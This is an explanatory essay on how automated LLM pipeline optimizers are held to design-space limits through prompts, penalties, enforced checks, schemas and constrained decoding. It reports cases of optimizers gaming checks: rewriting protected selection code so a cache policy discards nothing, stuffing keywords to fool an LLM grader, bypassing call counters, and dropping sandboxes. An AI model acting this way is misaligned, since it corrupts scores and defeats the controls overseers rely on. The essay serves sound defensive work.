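# Keeping a language-model pipeline optimizer within its permitted design space

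## How a language model optimizes a pipeline, and what a design-space limit is

A language-model pipeline is a program that calls one or more language models, and usually some tools, in some order to do a task. A typical example is the question answerer on a company's website, which searches a set of documents, puts the most relevant passages into a prompt, calls a model and returns the reply. Engineers have mostly built and tuned such programs by hand, but in recent years researchers have begun to give the job to a language model, which rewrites the pipeline, checks the new version's score, and rewrites it again. The optimizer is that model together with the loop around it, and each version it proposes is a candidate.

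People who run such searches often want every candidate to stay within certain bounds: approved models only, a cap on the number of calls, no access to the network. Writing the bounds down is easy. Holding the optimizer to them is harder, and the reasons lie in how the loop works. (Research papers mostly call the pipeline a "harness", sometimes a "workflow" or "scaffold".)

### The optimization loop

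*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop. The search begins with some working pipelines that people wrote. The system runs each one on a set of tasks and stores its code, scores and execution traces, which record prompts, tool calls and model outputs. The optimizer in these experiments was Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It looks through the stored files with ordinary terminal commands, picks earlier candidates to build on, guesses why they failed, and writes one or more new ones.

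A short validation script imports each new candidate, calls its functions on a few examples, and discards candidates that crash. A separate program runs the rest on the tasks, scores them, and stores the results before the next round begins. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the candidates with the best trade-offs between measures such as accuracy and prompt length. These are the candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. A typical run evaluates about 60 candidates over 20 rounds.

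The optimizer opened a median of 82 files per round (range 69 to 99) in the most demanding run, which used TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 hard tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. About four in ten of those files were code from earlier candidates, and another four in ten were execution traces. On a text-classification problem, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the optimizer could read traces, and 34.6% when it had only code and scores. This access matters for enforcing limits, because the optimizer can also study the records of rejected candidates if they are in the same folders.

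Lee and colleagues normally divide the tasks into a search set, whose scores and traces guide the optimizer, and a held-out set for a final test, whose results the optimizer never sees. In the TerminalBench-2 run, however, they used the same 89 tasks for search and final evaluation, because the benchmark was small and expensive and a split would have weakened the signal. They instead checked for memorized answers by hand and with pattern searches over the code. The 82-file figure comes from this run, which had the least separation between search and test.

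The goal of the search fits on one line:

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ], with x drawn from X and τ from p(H, M, x)

H is a pipeline and M is the fixed model inside it. A task x is drawn from a distribution of tasks X. Running the pipeline on x produces a trajectory τ, which is everything that happens in that run, and the function r gives the trajectory a score. The goal is to find the pipeline with the highest expected score. The formula doesn't restrict H, so any bound has to come from elsewhere.

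The formula is also an average, which can rise because the pipeline solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more reliably. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, optimized pipelines with the Meta-Harness method and then ran the old and new versions many times per task. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the success rate per attempt rose by 25.14 percentage points. Most of the improvement was in reliability, since 21.02 of those points came from tasks that the original pipeline could already solve at least once in 64 tries. The new pipeline solved seven tasks that the old one never had, and lost four that the old one had solved.

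Some newer systems let the optimizer control even more of the loop. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose when to run an evaluation and which training tasks to run it on, within a budget of $5 to $25. A proxy between the optimizer and the model service counts tokens and blocks web access. When the budget runs out or the optimizer stops, the system freezes the pipeline, and a separate evaluator scores it on test tasks.

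### From a table of settings to every program

Automatic tuning is much older than language models, and in its classical form the question of limits hardly arises. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, put the classical form and the new one side by side. The job was to tune the script that trains a small language model. For the classical algorithms the team drew up a table of 14 settings, each with a type and a range: depth is a whole number from 4 to 24, weight decay a number from 0 to 0.5, and so on. An algorithm that picks values from this table cannot return a depth of 25, let alone open a network connection. In the other arm a language model edited the training script directly, a search space that the team labelled "Unconstrained". (The table did no harm to the results here: the best classical method and the best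 code-editing agent finished almost level.)

A table of permitted ranges covers only the limits it lists, so a combination of permitted values can still fail. The team also capped memory at 80 gigabytes, and random picks from within the permitted ranges ran out of memory in 56% of trials.

An earlier paper, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), is at the other extreme. It splits the problem into a search space (which systems the method can represent), a search algorithm and an evaluation function, and points out that most earlier methods searched only over prompts. Such a search could never find a pipeline with a different order of steps, however good that pipeline was. Hu, Lu and Clune instead had GPT-4 write the whole pipeline as a Python function, on top of a framework of under 100 lines that supplied basics such as model queries. Python is Turing complete, meaning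 it can express any computation that a computer can carry out, so in principle the search can reach any pipeline.

The model wrote a candidate, reviewed it twice for novelty, ran it on validation tasks with up to five attempts at repair, and added it to an archive that informed the next candidate. The best candidates beat the best hand-designed pipelines by 13.6 points on a reading-comprehension score and by 14.4 percentage points in mathematics. For safety, Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. These precautions apply to code the model has already written and don't limit which programs it may write.

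Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had the same model solve tasks with a pipeline and then edit that pipeline. The prompt let it add, delete or change nearly anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a 49-line starting pipeline grew to 430 lines in five rounds and 524 in seven, and gained compaction of long histories and independent review of its own answers. The search still had limits. The model could edit only the pipeline, not the interface that calls the model and records the run. It could reach only a few internet sites, such as package registries, and a cap on new lines per round fell from 500 to 100. Xu added the cap after trial runs without one had filled the pipeline with patterns that held only for individual tasks.

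Most current work falls between having the optimizer choose from a fixed table and letting it change anything. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that search runnable code and methods that assemble graphs from a fixed vocabulary of typed operations. In *HERA* (2026), the optimizer may rewrite prompts, memory, control logic and several other kinds of component, but it cannot change the scoring rules, data splits or execution budgets. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) redefines the editable region, the code that the optimizer is meant to change, each round. This region consists of the entry function and any functions that ran during the failures under study. The optimizer may also add helper functions, but the total number of new and modified functions is capped.

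### Why people restrict the space

Limiting the design space helps control cost, protect privacy and keep the pipeline understandable. Limits are also needed because a pipeline can have properties that none of its parts has, and approving the parts one by one does not catch these. For example, a function that searches company documents and a function that calls a model are each harmless on their own. But if the model call repeats until the model rates its own answer as satisfactory, there is no limit on what one question can cost. If the pipeline saves each reply to a file and reads the file next time, it has a memory, and one customer's details may appear in another customer's answer.

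Optimizers add such structure because it raises scores. Lee and colleagues report a text classifier that drafts a label in one model call, retrieves past examples for and against the draft, and chooses the final label in a second call. Their mathematics pipeline uses keywords to assign each problem to one of four retrieval procedures. The winning pipeline on TerminalBench-2 runs a shell command before the first model call to list the machine's files, programming languages and memory. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), one selected pipeline kept every prompt unchanged and only added four checks to the function that carries out each step.

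These edits are ordinary, sensible engineering, but they change what the program can do, and a reviewer who looks only at prompts will miss them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating every such edit like "a code change to a safety-critical runtime", with safety conditions that must continue to hold and a way to roll back.

### A running example

Consider an invented company that wants a pipeline to answer customers' questions from its own documents. The first version, written by hand, retrieves five passages, calls a model once and returns the reply. An optimizer may now rewrite it. The score is the share of search-set questions that a grader marks as correctly answered. The company sets six limits:

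1. The pipeline uses only two named models.
2. It makes at most eight model calls per question.
3. It reads only the document store and has no network access. (Model calls go through a client program that the company supplies.)
4. It keeps nothing between one question and the next.
5. No model output decides which step runs next.
6. Nothing in the search changes the scorer, the limits or the optimizer.

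The pipelines from the Meta-Harness experiments show how such limits apply. The shell command that surveys the machine breaks limit 3 because it reads outside the document store. The draft-and-settle classifier makes only two calls, well within limit 2, but it depends on a growing memory of past examples, which limit 4 forbids. The keyword router passes limit 5 because it branches on the text of the question, whereas a router that branched on a model's reply to "is this about billing?" would fail.

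In the draft-and-settle design, the model's first answer determines what the next search looks for, but not whether that search happens. Limit 5, as worded, permits this. If the company wanted to forbid it, it needs to reword the limit, because no check can correct a limit that doesn't express what the company meant.

### Design space, limits and checks

The design space is the set of pipelines that the people in charge permit, and a design-space limit is a condition that every permitted pipeline must meet. If the company's limits are L1 to L6, the design space D contains exactly the pipelines H that meet all six, and the optimizer searches for the best H in D. A fixed framework can also define the space. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) defines its "admissible harness space" as the pipelines that one such framework can express. They all use the same component types and execution mechanisms,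 and only the contents can vary.

A limit on every run is stricter than a limit on the average. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write constraints directly into the optimization problem, including E[C(τ)] ≤ B, which requires that the expected token cost of a task not exceed a budget B. A pipeline that uses very few tokens on 99 questions and a huge number on the hundredth can meet this constraint, but it violates limit 2, which must hold for each question, including future ones.

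Nobody can inspect all possible questions, so the company relies on a check, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. A check is sound for a given limit if it never accepts a candidate that breaks that limit. Accepting such a candidate is called a false acceptance. Suppose the company runs each candidate on 200 questions and accepts it if it never makes more than eight model calls on a question. A candidate that makes one call for questions in English and twelve for questions in Portuguese will pass if all 200 are in English. The check is therefore unsound, and this false acceptance can happen even if the optimizer did not design the candidate to evade the check.

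A check that rejects every candidate is sound, so the difficulty is making a sound check that still accepts good candidates. Soundness must also be judged separately for each limit, because a check can be sound for limit 1 and worthless for limit 4. The validation script in Meta-Harness tests only whether a candidate runs, and a candidate that breaks all six of the company's limits may still run very well.

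### Three failures that people confuse

People tend to say that the optimizer "cheated" or "got out" when an optimized pipeline turns out badly. They use those words for three different failures, which need different remedies.

One way an optimizer can fail is by leaving the design space. For example, a candidate pipeline might keep calling the model until two answers agree, making twelve calls on a hard question. This breaks limit 2, and also limit 5, because the model's answers determine whether another call happens. It is a violation even if the pipeline improved its score honestly. The remedy is a better check or an environment that blocks the ninth call.

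Reward hacking is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines it practically as altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers or exploiting gaps between a task and its checks. It doesn't count reusing public code, and it puts false claims of success in a separate category. Much reward hacking stays within the design space, but some also leaves it. For example, editing the scorer breaks limit 6.

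In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes two cases from months of running prompt optimizers in production. In one, the grader was a language model that favoured certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the pipeline became no better at finding defects.

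In the other case, the optimizer replaced a prompt's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The evaluation code could not read the resulting output and silently filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. That default was closer to the human ratings than the original output had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the prompt without a rubric won. This is a field report on small test suites, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that they can happen through edits to prompt text alone, which the optimizer was meant to make. A sound check for each of the company's six limits could accept both prompts. Only a better scorer, or a test aimed at this kind of trick, would reject them.

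In the remaining kind of failure, a candidate is permitted and its score is accurate, but it still behaves badly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow, an optimizer that searches over pipelines written as code, to improve a pipeline for programming problems. The winning pipeline after 20 rounds looked harmless. It made three independent attempts at the program, then chose the best one. But when the team tested both pipelines with requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% with the old pipeline to 5.6% with the new one, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to choose the more complete answer, which is the more dangerous one when the request is for malware. Adding an instruction to mind safety lowered the success rate only to 77.5%.

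This result comes from one optimized pipeline, built on a model that rarely refused to begin with, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. The mechanism is plausible well beyond this case, though. The scorer measured programming ability, as intended, and was not designed to measure refusals.

In the company's case, a candidate might answer more questions correctly because it quotes documents at greater length, including a complaint file that names another customer. The candidate reads only the document store, makes two calls and keeps no memory, so it complies with all six existing limits and correctly passes every check. To catch the leak, the company has to add a seventh limit or test for it directly.

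## Limits that are only stated or only scored

The company's six limits have no effect until the company includes them in the search in some form. For example, limit 2 allows at most eight model calls per question. The company can state this limit in the optimizer's prompt, a code comment or an instruction file. It can score the limit by taking points off candidates that make too many calls. Or it can enforce the limit by having the client program that carries all model calls count them and refuse the ninth.

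A stated limit works only if the optimizer reads, understands and follows it. A scored limit works only while the penalty for breaking it exceeds the points gained. An enforced limit works even if the optimizer ignores it, provided the mechanism is correct and the candidate can't bypass it. For instance, if a candidate can call the model service without going through the client program, the client's count will miss those calls.

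People easily mistake a stated limit, such as a comment that says "do not edit below this line", for an enforced one.

### Markers that nothing enforced

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake and documented it in detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. Their method, CacheCraft, searches for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a key-value cache, which can grow larger than the model itself. An eviction policy is a short program that decides which tokens to keep in the cache. A good policy discards most of them while still letting the model answer correctly. The policy runs underneath a pipeline, but CacheCraft searches for it with the same kind of loop that a pipeline optimizer uses.

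Each candidate policy had one function that scored every token and another that selected the highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed budget. The evaluation harness ran each policy on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-context tasks scored out of 100. Without compression, the model under test scored 95.7.

The search ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In an early series of four runs, the optimizer could edit both functions. Two of the runs scored 95.6, almost exactly the score without compression, at a setting that should have discarded 88% of the cache. When the team checked which tokens the two policies kept, they found that both kept all of them. The optimizer had deleted a few characters from the line that selects the top tokens, so the function returned the complete list in a new order. The evaluation harness never compared the length of the list with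 the budget, so it rewarded policies that discarded nothing. With the line restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, against 84.6 for the team's best policy.

This was reward hacking within the editable region. In the next version of the starting program, the team narrowed that region to the scoring formula. The selection function was now outside a pair of comment markers, and comments in the file explained the arrangement. The team then started three searches of 1,500 iterations each, using Qwen3.5, a fairly small open-weight model, as the optimizer with its reasoning mode off. Two of the searches stalled, and one finished.

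At iteration 1073 of that search, the best candidate was genuine. It discarded 83% of the cache and scored 90.70, about half a point below the team's best policy at that setting. At iteration 1264, a new best candidate scored 95.61, matching the score without compression. The optimizer had rewritten the protected selection function and removed the same few characters as before, so this policy also kept the whole cache. The search made it the new leader and discarded the genuine candidate from iteration 1073. Earlier in the same run, the optimizer had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5.

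Poudel and colleagues traced the problem to two gaps in OpenEvolve. The optimizer submits each edit as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. The code that applies these edits did not check whether the passage to find lay between the markers, although the team had assumed that it did. The default prompt also failed to mention the markers and simply asked for improvements to the program. (The paper is not quite consistent here. Another appendix describes the prompt as asking for changes to the marked block, so the optimizer may have had some notice. It also received the whole file, including the comments.)

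The one completed run shows that a single edit to protected code can take over a search, because nothing later removes the edit and a high score promotes it. It isn't enough to tell how often this happens. In *Candidate evaluation issue*, Harshith35, a user of the same software, separately reported that a 32-billion-parameter model was changing code outside the markers in a Java test file, in a run of only three iterations.

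The proposed repair would add about ten lines of code to reject any edit whose target lies outside the markers. A new sentence in the prompt would state this rule and warn that the system discards edits that break it. The evaluation harness would also test for outputs that do nothing, such as a list of the wrong length. Only the added code enforces the editable region, but the output test is also needed because it would have caught the early incidents, in which the optimizer touched no protected code.

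Rejecting edits by position protects a function's text but doesn't guarantee its behavior. CacheCraft's selection function reads its budget from a data object that the scoring code also receives. If the scoring code can alter that object, it can raise the budget to the full length of the prompt, and the unedited selection function will then keep everything. An output test catches this only if it compares the result with a budget stored somewhere the candidate can't change.

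It is unclear whether OpenEvolve has adopted the repair. According to OpenEvolve's documentation, published with version 0.4.0 in September 2026, users should list what the model "MUST NOT CHANGE" in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. The documentation doesn't mention a check on edits outside the markers. The version numbers don't resolve this either, because Poudel and colleagues say they used version 0.5.1, while pepy.tech's *openevolve* page lists 0.4.1, from November 2, 2026, as the latest release. Anyone who relies on the markers can quickly test them by submitting an edit to a protected line and seeing whether it is accepted.

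Other systems use the same kind of markers. ShinkaEvolve, another open-source program of this type, has tests in *test edit base* that fail if a full rewrite by the model changes text outside the markers. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the code around the marked block as "immutable boilerplate". That description is reassuring only if some code compares the protected text before and after each edit, since CacheCraft's starting program had comments to much the same effect.

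### Why selection favours candidates that break the rules

A stated limit can influence what the optimizer proposes, but the search selects among proposals by score alone. If breaking the limit raises the score, the search tends to select violations even when they are rare.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) saw this happen in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, one of the earliest experiments of the kind. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that asks a language model for better versions of another program and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code, so each round produced the improver for the next. The improver had limits on the number of model calls, samples per call and score queries.

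When the team did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs stayed within them at first. But the programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those. This requires no intent from the optimizer, only an occasional candidate that exceeds the limits and a selection step that picks it for its higher score.

The written limits were part of the program under revision, and the model often left them out of its rewrites for the sake of "simplification". The team therefore moved them into the description of the scoring function, but notes that the model may pay less attention to limits kept apart from the code it is editing. For the company, this means the authoritative copy of limit 2 should not be a comment inside the candidate's own code, where the next rewrite can delete it.

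To enforce the limits, the team gave the improver access to the model through an object that counted calls. In at least one proposal, the generated code tried to create a new object with a larger allowance. The company's client program would have the same problem if a candidate could start a second copy of it with a fresh count.

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model drops a safety restriction without being asked. The starting program ran new code in a sandbox that a setting in the program's text could switch off. They had each model write 10,000 independent improvements and searched the results for signs of code running outside the sandbox. GPT-4 produced such code in 0.42% of its proposals (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 0.57%), and GPT-3.5 in 0.12% (0.07% to 0.21%).

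The team then repeated the test with a written warning next to the setting. The rates were 0.46% for GPT-4 and 0.17% for GPT-3.5, slightly higher than before, though neither difference was statistically significant. The GPT-4 samples were large enough to detect a halving of the rate, but not to rule out a small benefit from the warning. Where the generated comments discussed removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

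The rates are rough because the team counted violations with a simple text search, which misses subtler ways around the sandbox and may also count some harmless code. Both models are also long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current optimizer would do.

The arithmetic carries over. If each proposal independently has a 0.42% chance of dropping the sandbox, a search with 60 candidates, the typical size of a Meta-Harness run, has about a 22% chance of producing at least one that does. A search of 1,500 iterations, like CacheCraft's, would produce about six on average and almost certainly at least one. If dropping the sandbox also improves the score, the optimizer will build later candidates on even a single such proposal.

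### How a candidate outbids a penalty

A penalty does affect selection, which makes it stronger than a sentence in a prompt. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, use the idea to extend the Meta-Harness approach from accuracy alone to accuracy, safety and token use together. Their search ranks each pipeline h by one number:

R(h) = accuracy(h) + λₛ · safety(h) − λₜ · tokens(h)

Accuracy and safety run from 0 to 1, and tokens(h) is the pipeline's token use. The weights λₛ and λₜ set how much safety and token use count relative to accuracy. Mukherjee and Tanjim set λₛ to 1, so a point of safety counts as much as a point of accuracy. They chose λₜ so that saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy.

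The safety score comes from requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for some, such as an order for a bottle of tequila from a user who has hepatitis. Half of the score is for refusing the dangerous requests, and half is for helping with matching harmless ones. A pipeline can't game the measure by refusing everything, because it would get only 0.5.

Including safety in the ranking made a large difference. The resulting pipelines reached 0.781 on the safety tests, compared with 0.569 for pipelines from a search that optimized accuracy only. Average accuracy on the seven other kinds of task rose too, from 0.478 to 0.539. So a scored objective can steer a search well. It still doesn't set a limit, as a small invented example shows:

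| Pipeline | Accuracy | Safety | Tokens | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 700 | 1.393 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1,700 | 1.403 |

Suppose the people in charge consider anything below 0.75 on safety unacceptable. Pipeline B is below that line and uses more than twice as many tokens, yet it wins because its ten extra points of accuracy outweigh both. The formula is working correctly, since it allows higher accuracy to make up for lower safety. A limit would rule out Pipeline B however accurate it was.

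The same thing can happen with limit 2. Say the company subtracts one percentage point from the score for every call over eight, averaged over all questions. A permitted candidate answers 70% of the questions correctly. Another candidate keeps calling the model until two answers agree, which takes twelve calls on 5% of the questions, and it gets 73% right. Its average excess is 0.2 calls per question, so it loses 0.2 points and wins with 72.8.

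A candidate that gains g points and exceeds the limit by an average of v wins whenever g > λv, where λ is the penalty per unit of excess. The company could raise λ, but an average penalty always leaves room for a good candidate to break the limit occasionally. At 20 points per extra call, the rival drops to 69 and loses. But a candidate that gets 75% right, mostly because it searches the documents better, and makes twelve calls on only 1% of the questions loses just 0.8 points and wins with 74.2.

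Replacing the score closes this loophole. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) runs small models on open mathematical problems with a system built on OpenEvolve. A candidate whose solution breaks the rules of the problem, for example by letting circles overlap in a packing task, scores −0.1 however good the solution otherwise looks. Crashes and timeouts get −0.2, and proposals that change nothing get −0.3. Valid solutions score zero or more, so no invalid candidate can outrank a valid one. Poudel and colleagues now similarly treat a policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens as invalid output, not as a low-quality policy.

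This kind of rule acts through the score, but it works as an enforced limit because no amount of accuracy can make up for a violation. Like a penalty, it catches only the violations that show up on the test questions.

Mukherjee and Tanjim's system also enforces some limits outside the score. It checks each candidate's code before running it, and the environment limits a candidate to 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens. Token use is therefore both penalized and capped, which is sensible because the team would accept higher token use in return for enough accuracy, but only up to a point. The company could likewise reward candidates for using fewer than eight calls, as long as the client program still blocks the ninth.

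### What stated limits are good for

The limits still belong in the prompt. Stating one takes a sentence or two, and an optimizer that cooperates will then waste fewer proposals. Suppose the company's client program blocks the ninth call but nobody has told the optimizer. It may spend many rounds designing candidates that need ten calls, and learn the rule only from the failures. CacheCraft's long searches were limited to seven days each on one graphics processor, and only about 12% of the optimizer's proposals passed all the checks, so avoidable rejections used up scarce search time. This is why the proposed repair to OpenEvolve adds a sentence to the prompt even though the new code would reject the edits anyway. Lee and colleagues likewise gave the Meta-Harness optimizer an instruction file on what it could modify.

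Some evidence suggests that written guidance helps. Mukherjee and Tanjim gave their optimizer a safety file for each type of task that listed the permitted code libraries and the required output format. Without these files, the safety score fell from 0.781 to 0.716, while accuracy on other tasks barely changed. The files also determined how strict the code check was, so the written guidance may not account for the whole difference.

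Where text appears can matter as much as its content. In CacheCraft's early runs, the program's interface documented 17 signals that a policy could use. Four runs, totaling 2,000 iterations, never used any of the three that later proved most important. The team then made those signals required fields in the starting program, and the first 500-iteration run after this change produced a policy that used one of them and scored 90.14. The documentation granted permissions rather than setting limits, and the optimizer was a small model, but an optimizer could overlook a limit buried in documentation in the same way. Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to respect unenforced markers more often, though they did not test this.

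OpenEvolve's documentation recommends starting these instructions with a simple description of the goal, watching the search for 20 to 50 iterations, and then adding constraints where it goes wrong. It also warns that too many constraints can block useful changes. In one of its examples, for GPU code, the instructions forbid changing the function's signature or the "overall algorithm correctness". A few lines of code can check the signature, but correctness is much harder to check. Tests cover only part of it, so the written instruction may be the only safeguard for the rest until a person reviews the result.

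## Schemas and restricted workflow languages

The company can also prevent the optimizer from breaking a limit by having it fill in a form instead of writing code. An interpreter, a program that the company wrote, reads the form and runs the pipeline it describes. If the form accepts only two model names and the optimizer enters a third, the form fails to parse and nothing runs.

The schema specifies the fields a form may have and the types and values they may take. Validation compares each candidate with the schema. Validation protects a limit only if the interpreter does exactly what the form describes and is the only way to run a candidate. A schema also restricts only what candidates contain, so an optimizer with write access to the schema file could add a third model name to the list. Limit 6 therefore needs other protection.

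### Forms, operator graphs and typed graphs

The tightest kind of schema is a configuration with listed values. The company's might look like this:

```
model:     model-a or model-b
passages:  whole number from 1 to 20
drafts:    whole number from 1 to 5
vote:      yes or no
check:     yes or no
```

Each draft takes one model call, as do the vote, which picks the best draft, and the check, which compares that draft with the passages. The largest pipeline makes seven calls, so every valid form stays within limit 2. If the company raised the maximum number of drafts to eight, a valid form could make ten calls. JSON Schema, a common language for such descriptions, can restrict each field but can't add fields together, so a few lines of ordinary code would have to check the total. JSON Schema also accepts fields that the schema doesn't mention unless the author forbids them, which is risky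 if the interpreter passes unknown fields on to the model client.

This form describes only 800 pipelines, all with the same order of steps. AFlow, the optimizer behind the pipeline that lost its refusals, allows far more pipelines. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe its pipelines as nodes and edges. Each node is a model call that specifies the model, prompt, temperature (which controls randomness) and output format. The edges determine the order of the nodes and what passes between them. The team fixed the model, temperature and format, and let the optimizer change the prompts and edges. They also supplied operators, ready-made groups of steps for common jobs such as reviewing a draft, voting or running tests. One operator, Custom, makes a single model call with any prompt.

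The resulting search space is

S = { (P₁, …, Pₙ, E, O₁, …, Oₙ) }

where the P's are prompts, the O's are operators from the approved set, and E is the edges. It looks like a closed vocabulary, but E is Python code. Zhang and colleagues chose code because plain graphs handle branches and parallel steps awkwardly. An edge can therefore contain an open-ended loop, and the optimizer's prompt encourages loops. The same prompt says that "graph complexity should not exceed 10", which is a stated limit with no check behind it.

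Yue and colleagues classify AFlow as a typed operator graph, while *HierFlow* (2026) classifies it as code search, alongside Automated Design of Agentic Systems. For enforcement, it is safer to treat AFlow as code search, because fixing the model in a Python program works only if the candidate program can't create a second client with a different model.

Researchers have since used AFlow with tighter settings. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched over combinations of six operators. The pipelines could call only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, at most 20 times per run. These are the same kinds of limits as the company's limits 1 and 2. The optimizer could still rewrite the prompts.

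*MermaidFlow* (2025) has the optimizer write a flowchart in Mermaid, a text language for diagrams, instead of writing Python. Each node has a type that specifies its input and output. The search changes charts through a few kinds of edit, each with its own condition. For example, it may insert node v between nodes a and b only if a's output type matches v's input type and v's output type matches b's input type. An edit that meets its condition keeps a valid chart valid, so a search that starts from a valid chart and makes only such edits never leaves the permitted space.

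In practice, a language model makes the edits by writing out a new chart, and it sometimes gets them wrong. The team therefore added a checker, which compiles the chart to test its syntax and then applies five rules:

- The chart has a problem node and a return node.
- Every node lies on a path from the problem node to the return node.
- Those two nodes have the right type.
- Every other node has a type from the approved list.
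- Every voting node has at least two inputs.

If a chart fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

The checker provides a weaker guarantee than the proof. The permitted space excludes cycles, but Mermaid accepts charts that contain them. None of the checker's five rules tests for cycles or compares the types at the two ends of an edge. After a set number of failed attempts, the published algorithm returns the last chart even if it never passed the check. GPT-4o-mini then translates the chart into Python, and a translation error could violate a limit that the chart satisfied.

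These gaps matter little if the goal is fewer crashes, which was the team's main concern, but the company would need to close them. It would have to test for cycles and mismatched types, discard charts that never pass, and translate with an ordinary program. *PlanCompiler* (2026) comes closer to this. Its model picks nodes from a closed registry, and the system generates no code until the plan passes a set of structural checks. But the design also has an optional field for "glue code" written by the model, and such a field can turn a restricted language back into a general one. The reported experiments did not use it.

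### Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Validation wastes an attempt whenever a candidate fails. Grammar-constrained decoding avoids this by preventing the model from writing invalid text in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, and the software sets the probability of all the others to zero. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the permitted tokens after a text x as

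c(x) = { v in V : there is some y such that xvy is in L }

where V is the model's vocabulary and L is the set of valid texts. Once the optimizer has written "model:" in the company's form, the only tokens left are those that can begin an approved name.

Every finished text is then valid, but the model may never finish. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, point out that a text can hit the token limit even if a valid ending was possible at every step. Their decoder estimates in advance how far the text is from a valid ending and steers towards one. Models can also repeat themselves endlessly under constraints such as a JSON schema. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), small models do this more often.

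Constrained decoding can also make the candidates worse. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) explains that blocking tokens one at a time biases the model towards valid but inferior texts. Suppose the optimizer starts to write "repeat until two drafts agree" in a language that has only "repeat 3 times". After it writes "repeat", which is allowed, "until" is blocked, so it has to finish a loop that it might not have started if its choice of "repeat" had taken that restriction into account. An ideal method would weight each token by the total probability of all its valid continuations, but *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that computing this exactly is generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues approximate it with a small correction based on the parser's state, and their method runs almost as fast as plain blocking.

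Constrained decoding enforces limits no more strictly than validation, because both let through only texts in L. It reduces the number of rejected attempts, but it needs control over the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often restrict. For this reason, *Text2Model* (2026) checks the grammar after generation. An optimizer that works at a command line can also create a file by running a script, which bypasses any constraint on its own text. The interpreter should therefore validate every form it receives, however the optimizer produced it.

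### Counting model calls

Limit 2 shows what a restricted language makes easy. Suppose a candidate writes three drafts, takes one vote and runs one check. The optimizer then proposes two variants that allow retries when a call times out:

| Candidate | Most calls per question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three drafts, one vote, one check | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | Accepted |
| The same, with up to two retries of the whole pass | 3 × 5 = 15 | Rejected |
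| The same, with up to two retries of the check alone | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | Accepted |

The multiplier is 3 because two retries allow three attempts. If the check's verdict triggered the retry, a model output would determine what ran next, and the candidate would break limit 5 regardless of its count.

The counting program treats each model call as 1 and adds the counts of steps that run in sequence or in parallel. For a branch, it takes the larger side's count. For a loop with a fixed maximum, it multiplies the body's count by that maximum. The calculation always ends because every pipeline has finitely many parts, each with a finite count. The result is an upper bound on model calls that holds for every possible question, which testing on sample questions can't establish.

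The program can't calculate a limit for a loop that has no maximum number of repetitions, because it needs that number to multiply by. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimated number of repetitions for such loops. That is reasonable for predicting how much text a model will have to handle, which is the paper's purpose, but an estimate can't guarantee a limit. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces free-form code for processing long documents with a small library of trusted building blocks, so the number of calls is a known function of the document's length. To get a fixed cap, the company would also have to limit that length.

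The program must also account for what each operator does internally. AFlow's best pipeline for hard mathematics problems uses six operators: four Custom calls, a vote and one called Programmer. Programmer requests code from the model, runs it, and tries again if the code fails, for up to three attempts in total. The pipeline can therefore make up to eight model calls, but a check that counted operators would give six. Automatic retries inside the client program would cause the same kind of undercount.

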